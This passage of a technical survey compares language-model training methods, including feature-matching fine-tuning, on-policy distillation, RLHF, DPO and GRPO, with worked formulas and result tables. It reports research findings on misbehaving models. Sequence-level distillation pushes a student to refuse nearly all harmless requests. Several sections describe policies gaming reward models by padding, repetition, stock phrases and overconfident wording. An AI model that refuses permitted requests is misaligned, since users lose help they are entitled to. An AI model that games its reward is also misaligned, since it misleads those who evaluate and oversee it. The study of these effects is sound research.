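Held-out loss did not reveal the excess. Its correlation was 0.9997 with the average error on real text, but only 0.40 with the error per token on the model's own text. The hyperfitted models discussed earlier were trained entirely on reference text and repeated themselves much less than the originals, so teacher forcing does not inevitably make a model repeat itself.

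### Comparing features of completions

Jelassi, Kwun and colleagues (2026), in *Matching Features, Not Tokens*, measure the gap between completions and references and then train the model to reduce it. They feed each completion through a frozen copy of the starting model and record its internal activations a quarter, half and three-quarters of the way through the network. These numbers form a feature vector $\phi$. For a context $c$ with reference completion $y$, the loss is

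$$\left\| \mathbb{E}_{\hat{y} \sim p}\left[\phi(c, \hat{y})\right] - \phi(c, y) \right\|^2$$

where the average runs over completions $\hat{y}$ that the model itself writes.

For a 1.5-billion-parameter model after SFT, this distance rises with the length of the completion. It would rise even for a perfect model, because reference answers to the same prompt differ more as they get longer. The rise alone therefore does not prove that errors build up, and comparing methods at the same length is more informative.

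Their training method, *energy-based fine-tuning*, has the model write several short completions for each context. Each completion $\hat{y}_j$ of a group of $n$ gets the reward

$$r_j = 2\,\phi(\hat{y}_j) \cdot \phi(y) - \frac{2}{n-1} \sum_{i \ne j} \phi(\hat{y}_j) \cdot \phi(\hat{y}_i)$$

The first term rewards similarity to the reference. The second penalizes similarity to the other completions, so the model can't maximize the total reward by writing the same thing every time. The practical version also rescales the features so that a few strong ones don't dominate. A reinforcement-learning update then makes high-reward completions more probable.

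The table gives the best results on programming questions for the method, SFT, and reinforcement learning that rewards a program for passing its tests.

| Method | Accuracy, most probable tokens (%) | Held-out token loss | Feature distance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting model | 48.4 | 0.338 | 0.361 |
| SFT | 48.3 | 0.289 | 0.315 |
| Reinforcement learning on test results | 53.5 | 0.774 | 0.442 |
| Energy-based fine-tuning | 54.8 | 0.207 | 0.258 |

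Energy-based fine-tuning reached a lower token loss than SFT, which trains on that loss directly. The model wrote only 8 tokens at a time during training, but its advantage in feature distance grew on longer completions. Reinforcement learning on test results also uses the model's own text, yet it moved the model further from the references than it had been at the start. Training on its own text brings a model closer to the references only if the reward is designed to do so.

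The feature distance only partly explains the gains. On raw code without instructions, energy-based fine-tuning reached 54.8 per cent accuracy against SFT's 50.4, although their feature distances were almost equal, at 0.320 and 0.321. Replacing the feature network's weights with random ones hurt results only modestly. On translation, energy-based fine-tuning was only slightly ahead of SFT, at 0.725 against 0.717 on a standard quality score.

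These features also don't necessarily separate important errors from unimportant ones. "Big" and "large" probably have similar activations, but 1932 and 1923 may too. The experiments covered only code and translation, with models of up to 7 billion parameters. Each update takes longer than in SFT because the model has to write text first.

### A teacher scores the student's own text

Energy-based fine-tuning uses a fixed reference completion but no token-level scores. In on-policy distillation, a teacher model scores each token of the student's own answer, so no reference completion is needed. This resembles DAgger, with a language model as the expert.

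Write $q$ for the teacher's probabilities, which take the place of the reference authors', and $p$ for the student's. A common training signal for a token the student wrote is

$$d_t = \log q(y_t \mid x, y_{<t}) - \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

A positive $d_t$ makes the token more probable and a negative one makes it less so. In the hall example, the student gave "large" and 1923 a probability of 0.8 each. Suppose the teacher gives 0.45 to "large" and 0.02 to 1923. Then $d_t$ is −0.58 for the synonym and −3.69 for the false date, whereas SFT pushed both down equally. This works only if the teacher gives the true date a high probability.

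The *sequence-level* objective is the reverse KL divergence between complete answers:

$$L_{\text{seq}} = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{q(y \mid x)}\right] = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[-\sum_{u=1}^{T} d_u\right]$$

Changing the student's parameters also changes which answers it writes. The derivative therefore multiplies the total for each answer by the gradient of that answer's log-probability, which is a sum over its tokens. Terms that pair a token with an earlier $d_u$ average to zero, because a choice at position $t$ cannot affect what came before. This leaves the direction of improvement

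$$\mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[\sum_{t=1}^{T} \left(\sum_{u=t}^{T} d_u\right) \nabla \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

In the general formula of Wang and colleagues, the weight $c_t$ for the response-level objective is the sum of $d_u$ from the current token to the end. The *token-level* objective treats the text before each token as fixed, so its weight is just $c_t = d_t$. With the reverse KL divergence, both objectives have the same value for any student. Only their updates differ, because the token-level update ignores how a token affects later text.

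Suppose the student opens a paragraph with "However", and $d_t$ is 0.5 because the teacher gives the word a higher probability than the student does. The student then continues the contrast badly, and the next two tokens have $d_t$ of −1.0 and −1.5. If the answer ends there, the sequence-level weight on "However" is −2.0 and the token-level weight is +0.5.

### Why looking ahead can backfire

Taking later text into account sounds like an advantage for long answers. Strauss, Fowl and Razin (2026), in *Which Tokens, in What Order, and How Fast?*, show that it also creates a bias. The sequence-level update is equivalent to a token-level update with a distorted teacher,

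$$\tilde{q}(v) \propto q(v)\, e^{-K(v)}$$

where $K(v)$ is the reverse KL divergence between everything the student and the teacher would write after token $v$. Tokens that lead to easy agreement get a bonus. Strauss and colleagues call this the *future agreement bias*.

Suppose the teacher answers a harmless question 80 per cent of the time and refuses 20 per cent of the time, and one token decides which. A refusal is short and formulaic, so $K$ after that token might be 0.5. A helpful answer can go many ways, so $K$ might be 5, which is only 0.005 per token over 1,000 tokens. With these values, the distorted teacher refuses 96 per cent of the time. Longer answers make this worse, because $K$ adds up disagreement over all the remaining tokens.

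Strauss and colleagues tested this with a 1.7-billion-parameter student and an 8-billion-parameter teacher on 6,000 requests, half of them harmful. The teacher refused 17.5 per cent of the harmless requests, while the student refused nearly all of them after sequence-level training. Token-level training moved the student's refusal rates towards the teacher's. The same over-refusal appeared with a second pair of models. The bias may also explain earlier reports that sequence-level distillation produces repetitive or overly short text, since repetition is easy to predict and a text that has ended has no further tokens on which the two models' predictions can differ.

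They also proved that the correction can be very slow. In their example, the student must choose between two branches at every step, and only one path of $T$ steps is correct. If the first step is wrong, the teacher and student both choose at random from then on, so their probabilities agree perfectly. A single sequence-level update makes the wrong first step almost certain, and undoing it takes a number of updates exponential in $T^2$, whereas token-level training needs about $T \log T$ updates.

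The bias towards easy agreement helps when it leads to a good answer. If a problem has two solutions and the student can already follow one of them as the teacher would, sequence-level training finds that solution quickly. Token-level training pulls the student towards the teacher's most likely solution, which may be harder to learn. Strauss and colleagues showed this on an arithmetic task.

Token-level distillation also requires choosing which divergence to minimize at each position. The gradient of the reverse KL for a token is proportional to the student's probability of that token, much like that of the $-p$ loss in SFT. The forward KL lacks this factor. When Strauss and colleagues taught a student to use programming interfaces released after the student, training with the reverse KL was slow to raise the probability of the new names, while training with the forward KL quickly matched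 the student to the teacher. An equal mixture of the two also worked.

### Later tokens teach less

Training a student on its own text removes the mismatch between training and use, but the teacher then has to continue text that it would not have written. *On the Position Bias of On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports that, with a 0.6-billion-parameter student and a 4-billion-parameter teacher, training on the first 30 per cent of each response worked at least as well as training on all of it. Training on the last 30 per cent taught the student almost nothing.

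The researchers also let the teacher finish solutions that the student had begun. The more the student had written, the less often the teacher reached the correct answer, and its accuracy quickly fell towards the student's. They conclude that the teacher's guidance gets worse on unfamiliar text. But some of the drop may occur because a solution with several mistakes is hard for anyone to correct.

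Their remedy gives each token the weight

$$w_t = 1 - \frac{\sum_{k<t} |d_k|}{\sum_{k<T} |d_k|}$$

which starts at 1 and falls as disagreement between student and teacher accumulates. For a 4-billion-parameter student with a 30-billion-parameter teacher, average accuracy on three mathematics contests and two programming tests rose from 55.3 to 57.1 per cent. Most of the benefit was speed. After ten training steps the averages were 52.0 and 55.5.

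The result suggests that a token-level teacher's signals are least reliable on the last page of a report, because that page follows the most student-written text. The teacher still supplies as many signals there as on the first page. Nobody has shown that the decline in reliability is equally steep in prose. It might be gentler, since errors may be easier to recover from in an essay than in a proof.

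### Large updates for wording

Fang, Zhong and colleagues (2026), in *Reinforcing What the Student Has Learned*, used simple textual rules to sort the tokens of 8,192 solutions to mathematics problems. One group contained numbers, operators and mathematical terms, and another contained stylistic tokens such as discourse phrases, answer labels and formatting. The average size of $d_t$ was 1.23 for the stylistic tokens and 0.35 for the mathematical ones, a ratio of 3.5. A difference in phrasing can therefore cause a larger update than a difference in reasoning.

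These are averages per token. The solutions contained about 4.7 million mathematical tokens and 0.6 million style tokens, so mathematics still had roughly twice the total of style. Prose has many more places where the choice of token affects only the wording, so the balance could easily be worse there.

Fang and colleagues instead weighted each update by the difference between the student and its own pretrained version, before any post-training, keeping that weight only where the teacher's signal pointed in the same direction. Across five pairs of models, accuracy on mathematics rose by 8 to 10 percentage points over ordinary on-policy distillation. But the ratio between style and mathematics fell only from 3.5 to 3.1, so a smaller emphasis on wording is unlikely to explain most of the gain.

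The logarithm causes some of the trouble with these weights. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.08 and the teacher gives it 0.8, $d_t$ is 2.30. If the probabilities are 0.0001 and 0.001, $d_t$ is still 2.30, although both models consider the token very unlikely. In *DIAL-OPD*, Zhao, Xin and colleagues (2026) trained a small student only on the 10 per cent of tokens with the largest signals. Tokens to which both models gave a probability of at most 1 per cent made up 21 per cent of the selected tokens but 50 per cent of the total signal. Replacing them with other tokens raised accuracy on a mathematics test from 25.6 to 38.4 per cent.

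In the same study, training on a random 80 per cent of tokens reached 38.4 per cent, against 30.2 for training on all of them. With a larger student the benefit nearly disappeared, as training on a random 30 per cent of tokens reached 72.6 per cent, against 71.2 for all of them. Zhao and colleagues suggest that small students cannot absorb so many noisy token-level signals.

### The unit or the author?

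To separate the effect of token-level scoring from the effect of who wrote the text, it helps to keep the SFT loss and change only the text. Karan and colleagues did this with rewritten expert answers. At each step of the rewriting, their algorithm rejects any revision that loses the content, such as one with a different final result, and otherwise tends to keep revisions that the model finds more probable. The ideal result is the distribution

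$$p_C(y) \propto p(y)\, \mathbf{1}[y \in C]$$

where $C$ is the set of answers equivalent to the expert's. Of all the distributions that keep the content, this one is closest to the model's own.

On chemistry problems, SFT on the rewritten answers was more accurate than SFT on the originals and preserved more of the model's earlier abilities. It also beat a method that trained on the student's own text throughout. The token-level loss was the same, so the forgetting often blamed on SFT depends at least partly on whose text the model copies. Piskorz and colleagues, by contrast, found almost no difference in average accuracy between student-written and teacher-written text. The gap between the expert's wording and the model's may have been wider in the chemistry experiment, but neither study tested that explanation.

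The original form of exposure bias also arises because the model trains on text it didn't write. If a student trains on its own partial answers, its training text contains the kinds of errors it will make in use, and every token can still get a separate score. The measurements on GPT-2 suggest that skipping this does some damage, but far less than the worst case. In on-policy distillation, the teacher instead has to score unfamiliar text, which matters most towards the end of a long answer.

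Other faults come from the unit of scoring. Token-level distillation does not account for how the choice of a token affects later text, even when the student wrote all of the text. Rohatgi and colleagues' length factor applies to any sum of separate token scores, whoever wrote the tokens. Scoring the whole sequence against a teacher accounts for later text, but it can push the student towards refusals and other answers that are easy to agree on.

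The large updates for wording come instead from judging the student by how closely it matches another model. They occur even on the student's own text, and summing the same differences over a whole answer would not remove them. For a harmless change of phrasing to count for less than a false date, the score has to depend on what readers care about.

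## How feedback on whole responses trains a model

Suppose readers score complete descriptions of the hall for quality. Two responses that differ only in whether they say "big" or "large" get the same score, while a response with the wrong year gets a lower one. Training on enough of these scores can correct the year without discouraging the synonym.

### Raising and lowering whole responses

Training tries to raise the policy's expected score,

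$$J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}[r(x, y)]$$

where $r(x, y)$ is the score of response $y$ to prompt $x$. A reader's score is not a formula with a gradient, so the software can't calculate how a change of wording would alter it. It can, however, change how often the policy writes each response. Because $\nabla p = p \, \nabla \log p$, the direction of improvement is

$$\nabla J = \mathbb{E}_{y \sim p}\left[(r(x, y) - b) \sum_{t=1}^{T} \nabla \log p(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})\right]$$

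This is the *policy gradient*. Subtracting a constant baseline $b$ from the score $r$ leaves the expected gradient unchanged, because the probabilities of all responses add up to 1, but makes an estimate from a few samples less noisy. A common choice for $b$ is the average score of several responses to the same prompt. The difference $r - b$ is the *advantage*. In the general formula of Wang and colleagues, it is the weight $c_t$ on every token of the response.

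Suppose the policy writes four responses, which score 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1. The average is 0.5, so the advantages are +0.4, 0, 0 and −0.4. The update makes every token of the best response more probable and every token of the worst one less probable, and the two in the middle have no effect. If the worst response has 400 tokens and its only fault is one false sentence of 20 tokens, all 400 get a weight of −0.4, including the 380 that were fine.

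The damage to those 380 tokens averages out if similar text also appears in good responses while the false sentence keeps appearing in bad ones. The number of responses this takes depends on how much the error affects the total score. Suppose a false date lowers the score by 0.2, and everything else makes scores vary with a standard deviation of 0.2. With eight responses that contain the error and eight that don't, the expected difference between the groups' average scores is twice its standard error. In a long report, the same error might lower the score by only 0.01, and each group would need 3,200 responses to reach the same ratio. Scoring sentences or claims separately is one way to reduce that number.

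A low score also doesn't supply the right answer. Suppose the policy wrote the wrong year, 1923, to which it gave a probability of 0.8, and gave the correct year, 1932, a probability of 0.1. A weight of −0.4 lowers the logit of 1923 in proportion to 0.08 and raises the logit of 1932 in proportion to 0.04. The logits of all other tokens at that position also rise, each in proportion to the token's probability. The policy gets a reward for 1932 only after writing it, which takes about ten attempts at a probability of 0.1 and about 10,000 at a probability of 0.0001. SFT avoids this problem because the reference contains the correct token, which is a good reason to run SFT first. Lambert likewise warns that RLHF needs a strong starting point and can't solve every problem alone.

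### Learning the score from comparisons

People can't score every response that a policy writes during training, so a reward model usually does it. For a pair with preferred response $y^+$ and rejected response $y^-$, the reward model's loss is

$$L_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\left(r(x, y^+) - r(x, y^-)\right), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-z}}$$

If the preferred response scores 2 higher, the loss is 0.13. If it scores 2 lower, the loss is 2.13.

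Reinforcement learning then maximizes this score minus a penalty for moving away from the starting model $p_0$:

$$R(x, y) = r(x, y) - \beta \log \frac{p(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)}$$

The constant $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. According to Stiennon and colleagues, the penalty keeps the policy's responses varied and stops them from differing too much from the text the reward model was trained on.

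DPO follows from the same formula. The policy that maximizes the expected value of $R$ is

$$p^*(y \mid x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)} \, p_0(y \mid x) \, e^{r(x, y)/\beta}$$

where $Z(x)$ makes the probabilities add up to 1. Solving for the reward gives

$$r(x, y) = \beta \log \frac{p^*(y \mid x)}{p_0(y \mid x)} + \beta \log Z(x)$$

The last term is the same for both responses to a prompt, so it cancels in the reward model's loss. Replacing $p^*$ with the policy in training gives the DPO loss:

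$$L_{\text{DPO}} = -\log \sigma\left(\beta \log \frac{p(y^+ \mid x)}{p_0(y^+ \mid x)} - \beta \log \frac{p(y^- \mid x)}{p_0(y^- \mid x)}\right)$$

Suppose $\beta = 0.1$, and training has raised the log-probability of the preferred response by 3 and lowered that of the rejected one by 5. The expression in brackets is 0.8 and the loss is 0.37. The loss would be the same if the two log-probabilities had fallen by 2 and 10, so DPO can make a preferred response less probable as long as the log-probability of the rejected one falls further. Like the policy gradient, DPO gives every token of a response the same weight.

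*Best-of-n selection* uses the reward model without any further training. The model writes $n$ responses and the software returns the one with the highest score, so each answer takes $n$ times as much writing. Selection can make a response at most $n$ times as probable as it was before. With $n = 64$, the responses will usually include an answer that the model writes one time in 50, but rarely one that it writes one time in a million.

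### From shared words to human judgment

Early work on whole-response training computed the score with a formula, so it needed no reward model. *Sequence Level Training with Recurrent Neural Networks* (2015) used BLEU and ROUGE, two metrics that count the words and phrases an output shares with a reference answer. Its method, MIXER, combined the token-level loss with reinforcement learning on the metric, and improved results by 1 to 3 points over token-level training on every task. When training started from an untrained model, the combination worked only if reinforcement learning was introduced gradually.

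The gains were specific to the chosen metric. On summarization, MIXER trained on ROUGE had a BLEU score of 5.80, compared with 8.16 for ordinary token-level training and 9.32 for MIXER trained on BLEU. Training on ROUGE improved one count of shared words but worsened another, and neither count measures what a reader thinks of the summary.

Paulus, Xiong and Socher (*A Deep Reinforced Model for Abstractive Summarization*, 2017) also mixed the two kinds of training. Their model reached a ROUGE-1 score of 41.16 on a standard set of news articles, higher than any earlier model, and they reported that the mixture made summaries more readable. But a higher ROUGE score did not reliably mean a better summary. Stiennon and colleagues cite the paper for this point, and they found the same when they selected summaries by ROUGE. Quality peaked early, and at a much lower level than with a reward model.

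Their own experiment used human judgments instead. They ran SFT on 123,169 Reddit posts, each with the poster's own short summary as the reference answer. Labellers made about 65,000 comparisons between summaries from several versions of the model, the references and simpler baselines. The researchers trained a reward model on these comparisons, then ran reinforcement learning starting from the SFT model, with one reward per complete summary.

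Labellers preferred the resulting 1.3-billion-parameter model's summaries to the posters' own 61 per cent of the time, compared with 43 per cent for a supervised fine-tuning (SFT) model ten times as large. They still preferred the summaries of a 6.7-billion-parameter model trained with feedback about 65 per cent of the time after a correction for length. Labellers gave the top mark of 7 to 45 per cent of that model's summaries, 20 per cent of the SFT summaries and 23 per cent of the posters' own.

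These references are fairly easy to beat because ordinary Reddit users wrote them. The project also spent thousands of labeller hours on comparisons and could not put the same effort into high-quality demonstrations for SFT. The result is strong evidence that training on feedback works better than imitating Reddit users' summaries, but SFT on carefully written summaries might have narrowed the gap.

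The experiment also tested the token-level loss as a measure of summary quality. When labellers compared two summaries from the feedback-trained models, the SFT model gave the one they preferred a higher log-probability no more than half the time. ROUGE did no better than chance either, although it had matched labellers' preferences 57 per cent of the time on summaries from SFT models. The reward models matched their preferences 62 per cent of the time.

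At 62 per cent, the reward model still makes many mistakes, and a strongly optimised policy will learn to exploit them. Stiennon and colleagues trained a series of policies with weaker and weaker penalties. Labellers' ratings improved at first, then fell while the predicted ratings stayed high, until higher predicted ratings went with worse summaries.

### Longer answers in WebGPT

In *WebGPT*, Nakano, Hilton and colleagues (2021) moved from summaries to paragraph-length answers. They trained GPT-3 to search the web, quote passages and answer questions from a Reddit forum. Their data included about 6,000 demonstrations by people using the same browser as the model, and 21,500 comparisons between model answers. Labellers saw the quoted passages, so they could check whether the sources supported a claim without researching it themselves.

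The best system applied best-of-64 selection to the 175-billion-parameter SFT model. Labellers preferred its answers to those of the human demonstrators 56 per cent of the time. A model that only imitates people would probably not pass 50 per cent, though Nakano and colleagues note that it could if it made fewer random mistakes than the people it imitates. A separate group of contractors, given minimal instructions, preferred the system's answers to the top-voted Reddit answers 69 per cent of the time.

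Best-of-64 won 68 per cent of comparisons against the SFT model alone, and reinforcement learning won 58 per cent. Combining them added little to best-of-64. Both methods used the same reward model, so how the score is used matters. Best-of-64 lets the system visit many more websites and judge the results afterwards, and Nakano and colleagues suspect that reinforcement learning also exploited the reward model's errors more.

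Nakano and colleagues also found that careful tuning of the SFT model removed much of the advantage that reinforcement learning first seemed to have. More demonstrations would also have helped, but slowly, since each doubling raised the SFT model's reward-model score by only about 0.13. A 68 per cent preference corresponds to a difference of 0.75. If that trend continued, SFT alone would need more than 300,000 demonstrations to match best-of-64. This is a long extrapolation from 6,000, but it may explain why they found comparisons worth collecting.

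### Why two stages can beat one

In both experiments, the models trained with feedback had comparisons that the SFT models lacked. RLHF and DPO, however, can use exactly the same preference pairs, so any advantage of RLHF over DPO is harder to explain. *All Roads Lead to Likelihood* (2025) examines why a two-stage method like RLHF can beat direct likelihood training like DPO although it adds no information. The reward model's information about people's preferences comes only from the pairs, and using it to score new responses adds no human judgment. Both methods also fit the same statistical model, as the derivation of DPO shows. If every reward function had a matching policy and training found the exact optimum, both methods would produce the same policy.

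The argument for two stages is that a good scoring rule may be much simpler than a policy that satisfies it. For example, checking an essay for contradictions is easier than writing one without any. A simple rule takes fewer pairs to learn, and reinforcement learning then searches only for policies that score well under such a rule. DPO searches among all policies, including many that fit the pairs by accident. As in Foster and colleagues' bound, the number of examples needed grows with the logarithm of the number of candidates. If there were a thousand plausible scoring rules and a trillion plausible policies, DPO would need about four times as many pairs as two-stage training.

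The advantage can't come simply from a smaller network, since Stiennon and colleagues used reward models and policies of the same size. It depends on a large network learning a simple rule, so it should shrink when judging a text is nearly as hard as writing it.

Judging short summaries seems fairly easy to learn. When Stiennon and colleagues swapped the roles of the people in a summary, their larger reward model preferred the correct version 97 per cent of the time. When labellers improved summaries with small edits, the model preferred the edited version 83 per cent of the time, and a separate group of people did so 84 per cent of the time.

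Stories are harder for reward models to judge. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether models could pick the preferred story out of four. The best existing model, GPT-4o, succeeded 66.3 per cent of the time, and four of the eight specialized reward models did worse than the 25 per cent expected from guessing. An 8-billion-parameter reward model trained on about 100,000 pairs of stories reached 75.0 per cent. A reward model can therefore learn a good deal about stories, but this one's agreement with readers who judge independently could be lower than 75 per cent, because language models voted on most of the test's labels before people checked them.

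These results support the premise that some texts are easier to judge than others. They don't show that this difference explains RLHF's advantage, because neither project compared RLHF with DPO on the same pairs. The advantage might also come from training on the policy's current responses. DPO's pairs usually predate training, so DPO may not correct a fault that the policy develops later, while a reward model can penalize the fault as soon as it appears.

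### A composite reward for very long texts

Wu, Bai and colleagues (2025), in *LongWriter-Zero*, trained a 32-billion-parameter model to write texts of up to 14,000 tokens, using reinforcement learning in place of SFT. Their algorithm, group relative policy optimization (GRPO), samples a group of responses to each prompt and gives response $i$ the advantage

$$A_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r)}{\text{std}(r)}$$

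With scores of 0.9, 0.5, 0.5 and 0.1, the standard deviation is 0.28, and the highest and lowest responses get advantages of +1.41 and −1.41. Scores of 0.52, 0.50, 0.50 and 0.48 give the same advantages. Dividing by the standard deviation keeps training going when the responses are similar, but if a difference of 0.02 is noise in the scoring, it has as much influence as a real difference in quality.

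The reward had three parts:

- A length score gave full marks inside a target range, such as 2,700 to 3,300 words for a 3,000-word essay, and fewer outside it.
- A writing score came from a reward model trained on human-labelled pairs.
- A format score checked that a planning section came before the answer, and penalized repeated passages.

Wu and colleagues rescaled each part within the group and averaged the three advantages, so that no part would dominate just because its numbers were larger. They also removed the penalty for moving away from the starting model.

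The table compares the result with SFT on existing writing data, including long texts written by other models. It gives Elo ratings, which summarize wins and losses against six other models on 100 writing requests. Some of the models first had extra pretraining on 30 billion tokens, mostly from books and reports.

| Training | Original model | With extra pretraining |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 964 | 971 |
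| Reinforcement learning with a planning section | 1221 | 1447 |
| Reinforcement learning without a planning section | 668 | not reported |

On the usual Elo scale, the gap between 1447 and 971 means an expected win rate of about 94 per cent. But without a planning section, reinforcement learning scored well below SFT, though the two were almost level on a second test, WritingBench, at 8.04 and 8.08 out of 10. Whole-response rewards alone therefore don't explain the large lead in the table. The SFT data apparently contained no plans, so it would be useful to know how SFT performs when the references include them. Reinforcement learning also had a head start from the extra pretraining, because 1 per cent of the pretraining text was plans and answers from an earlier model trained with reinforcement learning.

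Language models did most of the judging. Qwen2.5-72B decided the Elo comparisons, and Wu and colleagues had also built their writing reward model from it, so the two models may share some preferences. GPT-4.1, an independent judge, preferred LongWriter-Zero to each of six strong competitors, with win rates from just over 62 to 98 per cent. Three human annotators also favoured it over two of those competitors, though with more ties, but they did not compare it with the SFT version.

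Wu and colleagues also describe how the policy exploited the rewards. It opened stories with stock phrases such as "Early morning", reached the target length with lightly reworded repetitions, and inserted sophisticated-sounding terms that added nothing. Their checks reduced these behaviors but did not eliminate them. The writing reward model did not measure detailed factual accuracy.

### Tournaments between reports

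A judge that reads one report at a time may give similar reports almost the same score. In *Tournament-GRPO*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2026) instead had an LLM judge compare a policy's reports with each other. The policy, a 7-billion-parameter model, searched the web and wrote eight reports for each question. The judge then compared them in a knockout tournament, using a list of criteria for that question.

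In the simplest version, the judge compares eight reports in a knockout tournament, and each win earns a point. One tournament takes seven comparisons and gives the winner 3 points, the runner-up 2, the losing semi-finalists 1 each and the other four nothing. Dividing by the highest total turns these into rewards of 1, 0.67, 0.33 and 0. Four reports get zero even if their quality differs, and a good report can be one of them if it meets the eventual winner in the first round. Repeating the tournament with new pairings reduces the effect of luck. Three tournaments take 21 comparisons, while comparing every pair takes 28.

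The table gives scores on Deep Research Bench, a test of research reports, after one and two passes through the training questions. The averages over all ten tournament settings are calculated from the published scores.

| Reward | After one pass | After two passes |
|---|---|---|
| No reinforcement learning | 32.1 | – |
| One overall score per report | 38.6 | 32.1 |
| Weighted average of scores on each criterion | 42.8 | 41.2 |
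| Scores on each criterion, normalized separately | 40.6 | 50.7 |
| Win rate over all pairs | 46.3 | 50.6 |
| Tournament, average of ten settings | 47.1 | 51.8 |
| Tournament, best setting | 52.3 | 55.1 |

The model trained on one overall score lost all its gains in the second pass. The best tournament beat the strongest alternative by 4.4 points, but much of that lead comes from the choice of setting. On average, tournaments were only about 1 point ahead, and four of the ten settings scored below the best alternative after two passes. Each result comes from a single training run, so some of the differences between settings may be due to chance.

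In these results, the same language model judged the reports during training and in the final test. Yang and colleagues therefore rescored the models from the first pass with a different judge. All four tournament settings they rescored still scored higher than comparing every pair, at 38.6 to 43.1 points against 35.5. This makes it unlikely that the policy had only learned to produce what one judge scores highly. However, the setting that scored highest with the original judge came third of the four with the new one. No human readers compared the reports.

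A tournament can rank eight reports more reliably than separate scores, but it doesn't identify the errors in any of them. If the winning report contains a false date, the update makes that date more probable along with the rest of the report.

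## How length distorts feedback on whole responses

The score of a whole response can depend on its length as well as its quality. Many judges give longer answers higher scores than people would. Even when a score is right, the update can spread the penalty for a long bad answer over so many tokens that each token's probability hardly changes. A judge may also overlook a single error in a very long response. These problems have different causes, so fixing one may not help with the others.

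### Do judges prefer longer answers?

In *A Long Way to Go* (2023), Singhal, Xu and colleagues found that much of the apparent benefit of RLHF came from length. They trained 7-billion-parameter models on three sets of preference data: the WebGPT comparisons, technical questions from Stack Exchange, and synthetic conversations from the RLCD dataset. To see how much of the reward gain length could explain, they compared answers of similar length before and after training. They also repeated the training with a reward based only on how close an answer was to a target length. The win rates below are against the SFT model, with language models as judges.

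| Data | Average tokens, SFT | Average tokens, after RLHF | Reward gain not due to length (%) | Win rate, learned reward (%) | Win rate, length-only reward (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| WebGPT | 100 | 230 | 2 | 58 | 56 |
| Stack Exchange | 203 | 257 | 53 | 58 | 59 |
| RLCD | 59 | 94 | 27 | 63 | 64 |

The length-only reward did about as well as the learned one everywhere, and the judges' preference for long answers doesn't fully explain this. On WebGPT questions, the length-only model's answers averaged 118 tokens. Picking the longest of eight SFT answers gave a higher average of 141 tokens but won only 48 per cent of comparisons. Singhal and colleagues suspect that the penalty for moving away from the starting model discourages repetition, so the policy has to reach the target length by being more descriptive.

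Not all newer reward models favour longer answers. In *One Bias After Another*, Fein, Lamparth and colleagues (2026) tested five reward models on school mathematics problems. Each model compared an incorrect answer of about 180 words with a correct one that was either concise (about 170 words) or padded (about 480). An older model did no better than chance at picking the correct answer when it was concise, but usually preferred it when it was padded. Several newer models had the opposite bias and sometimes preferred a concise wrong answer to a padded right one. Their developers had curated the training data to remove the preference for length, and apparently overcorrected.

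LLM judges also vary in how much they favour length. In *PRIMEAPE* (2026), which compares judges with human annotators in several languages, GPT-4o-mini favoured longer responses by 11.3 points more than people did, and Qwen2.5-7B by 1.9 points less. When the annotators called a comparison a tie but the judge picked a winner, the judge picked the longer response 69 per cent of the time. These cases are good evidence of bias, because the annotators saw no difference in quality that could justify the choice.

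*The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026) reports that doubling the length of a medical answer was associated with a rank 1.3 places better, or 2.7 places better in eight-turn conversations. This is weaker evidence of bias, because a longer medical answer may also contain more of what the patient or doctor needs.

### Penalizing length

One remedy is to subtract a penalty from the reward for every token in the response. When Singhal and colleagues tried this, training failed on two of their three data sets. Lamparth, Fein and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Bias Substitution*, shortened the responses of a 3-billion-parameter model by subtracting 4 or 8 points of reward per 100 tokens. But the model also became overconfident, and its accuracy on open-ended factual questions fell. Neither happened when they ran the same training without the penalty.

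Their explanation is that a reward model overvalues several features at once. When length no longer raises the reward, training shifts the policy toward the others, such as confident wording. This fits another result from Fein and colleagues, in which all five reward models scored a wrong answer higher when it was stated directly than when it came with an expression of doubt.

Standard tests of reward models would miss the problem, because they use a fixed set of responses and the change appears only in what the policy writes after training. Lamparth and colleagues surveyed 30 published works on correcting such biases, and none reported enough evidence to rule the problem out. A flat length penalty also works poorly for long reports. At 4 points per 100 tokens, a 3,000-token report loses 120 points even if it needs every word.

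### How averaging protects long bad answers

The averaging problem is separate from judges' preferences and can occur even when a program checks the answers perfectly. Suppose a group contains one response of 100 tokens and one of 1,000. GRPO, in its original form in *DeepSeekMath*, averages over the tokens of each response and then over the responses. The weights on a token in the short and the long response are

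$$\frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{100} = \frac{1}{200} \qquad \text{and} \qquad \frac{1}{2} \cdot \frac{1}{1000} = \frac{1}{2000}$$

If all 1,100 tokens go into one pool instead, each gets a weight of 1/1100.

Under the first rule, a bad response of 1,000 tokens spreads the same penalty over ten times as many tokens as one of 100. If the longer response repeats a phrase throughout, the update discourages each token of the phrase only a tenth as much as it would in the shorter one. A short good response also gets more encouragement per token than a long one. Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Understanding R1-Zero-Like Training*, conclude that the rule favours shorter correct answers and longer incorrect ones. They found the same division by response length in every popular open-source implementation they checked of PPO, an older algorithm whose published formula doesn't include it.

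*DAPO* (2025), a training system from ByteDance and Tsinghua University, averages the loss over the tokens of all responses to a prompt. Liu and colleagues' method, Dr. GRPO, divides the summed loss by a constant instead. It also drops GRPO's division by the standard deviation of the scores.

Equal weights per token give long responses more influence. If the short response in the example has an advantage of +1 and the long one −1, the pooled weights add up to

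$$\frac{100 - 1000}{1100} \approx -0.82$$

so the update mostly pushes probabilities down. *Heterogeneous Adaptive Policy Optimization* (2025) treats this as a bias, and *Balanced Aggregation* (2026) considers neither rule fully satisfactory. But the policy gradient is itself a plain sum over tokens. Dividing by a constant preserves its direction, while dividing each response by its own length does not. The imbalance is therefore a reason to expect noisy updates when there are few responses, and doesn't mean that equal weights per token are wrong.

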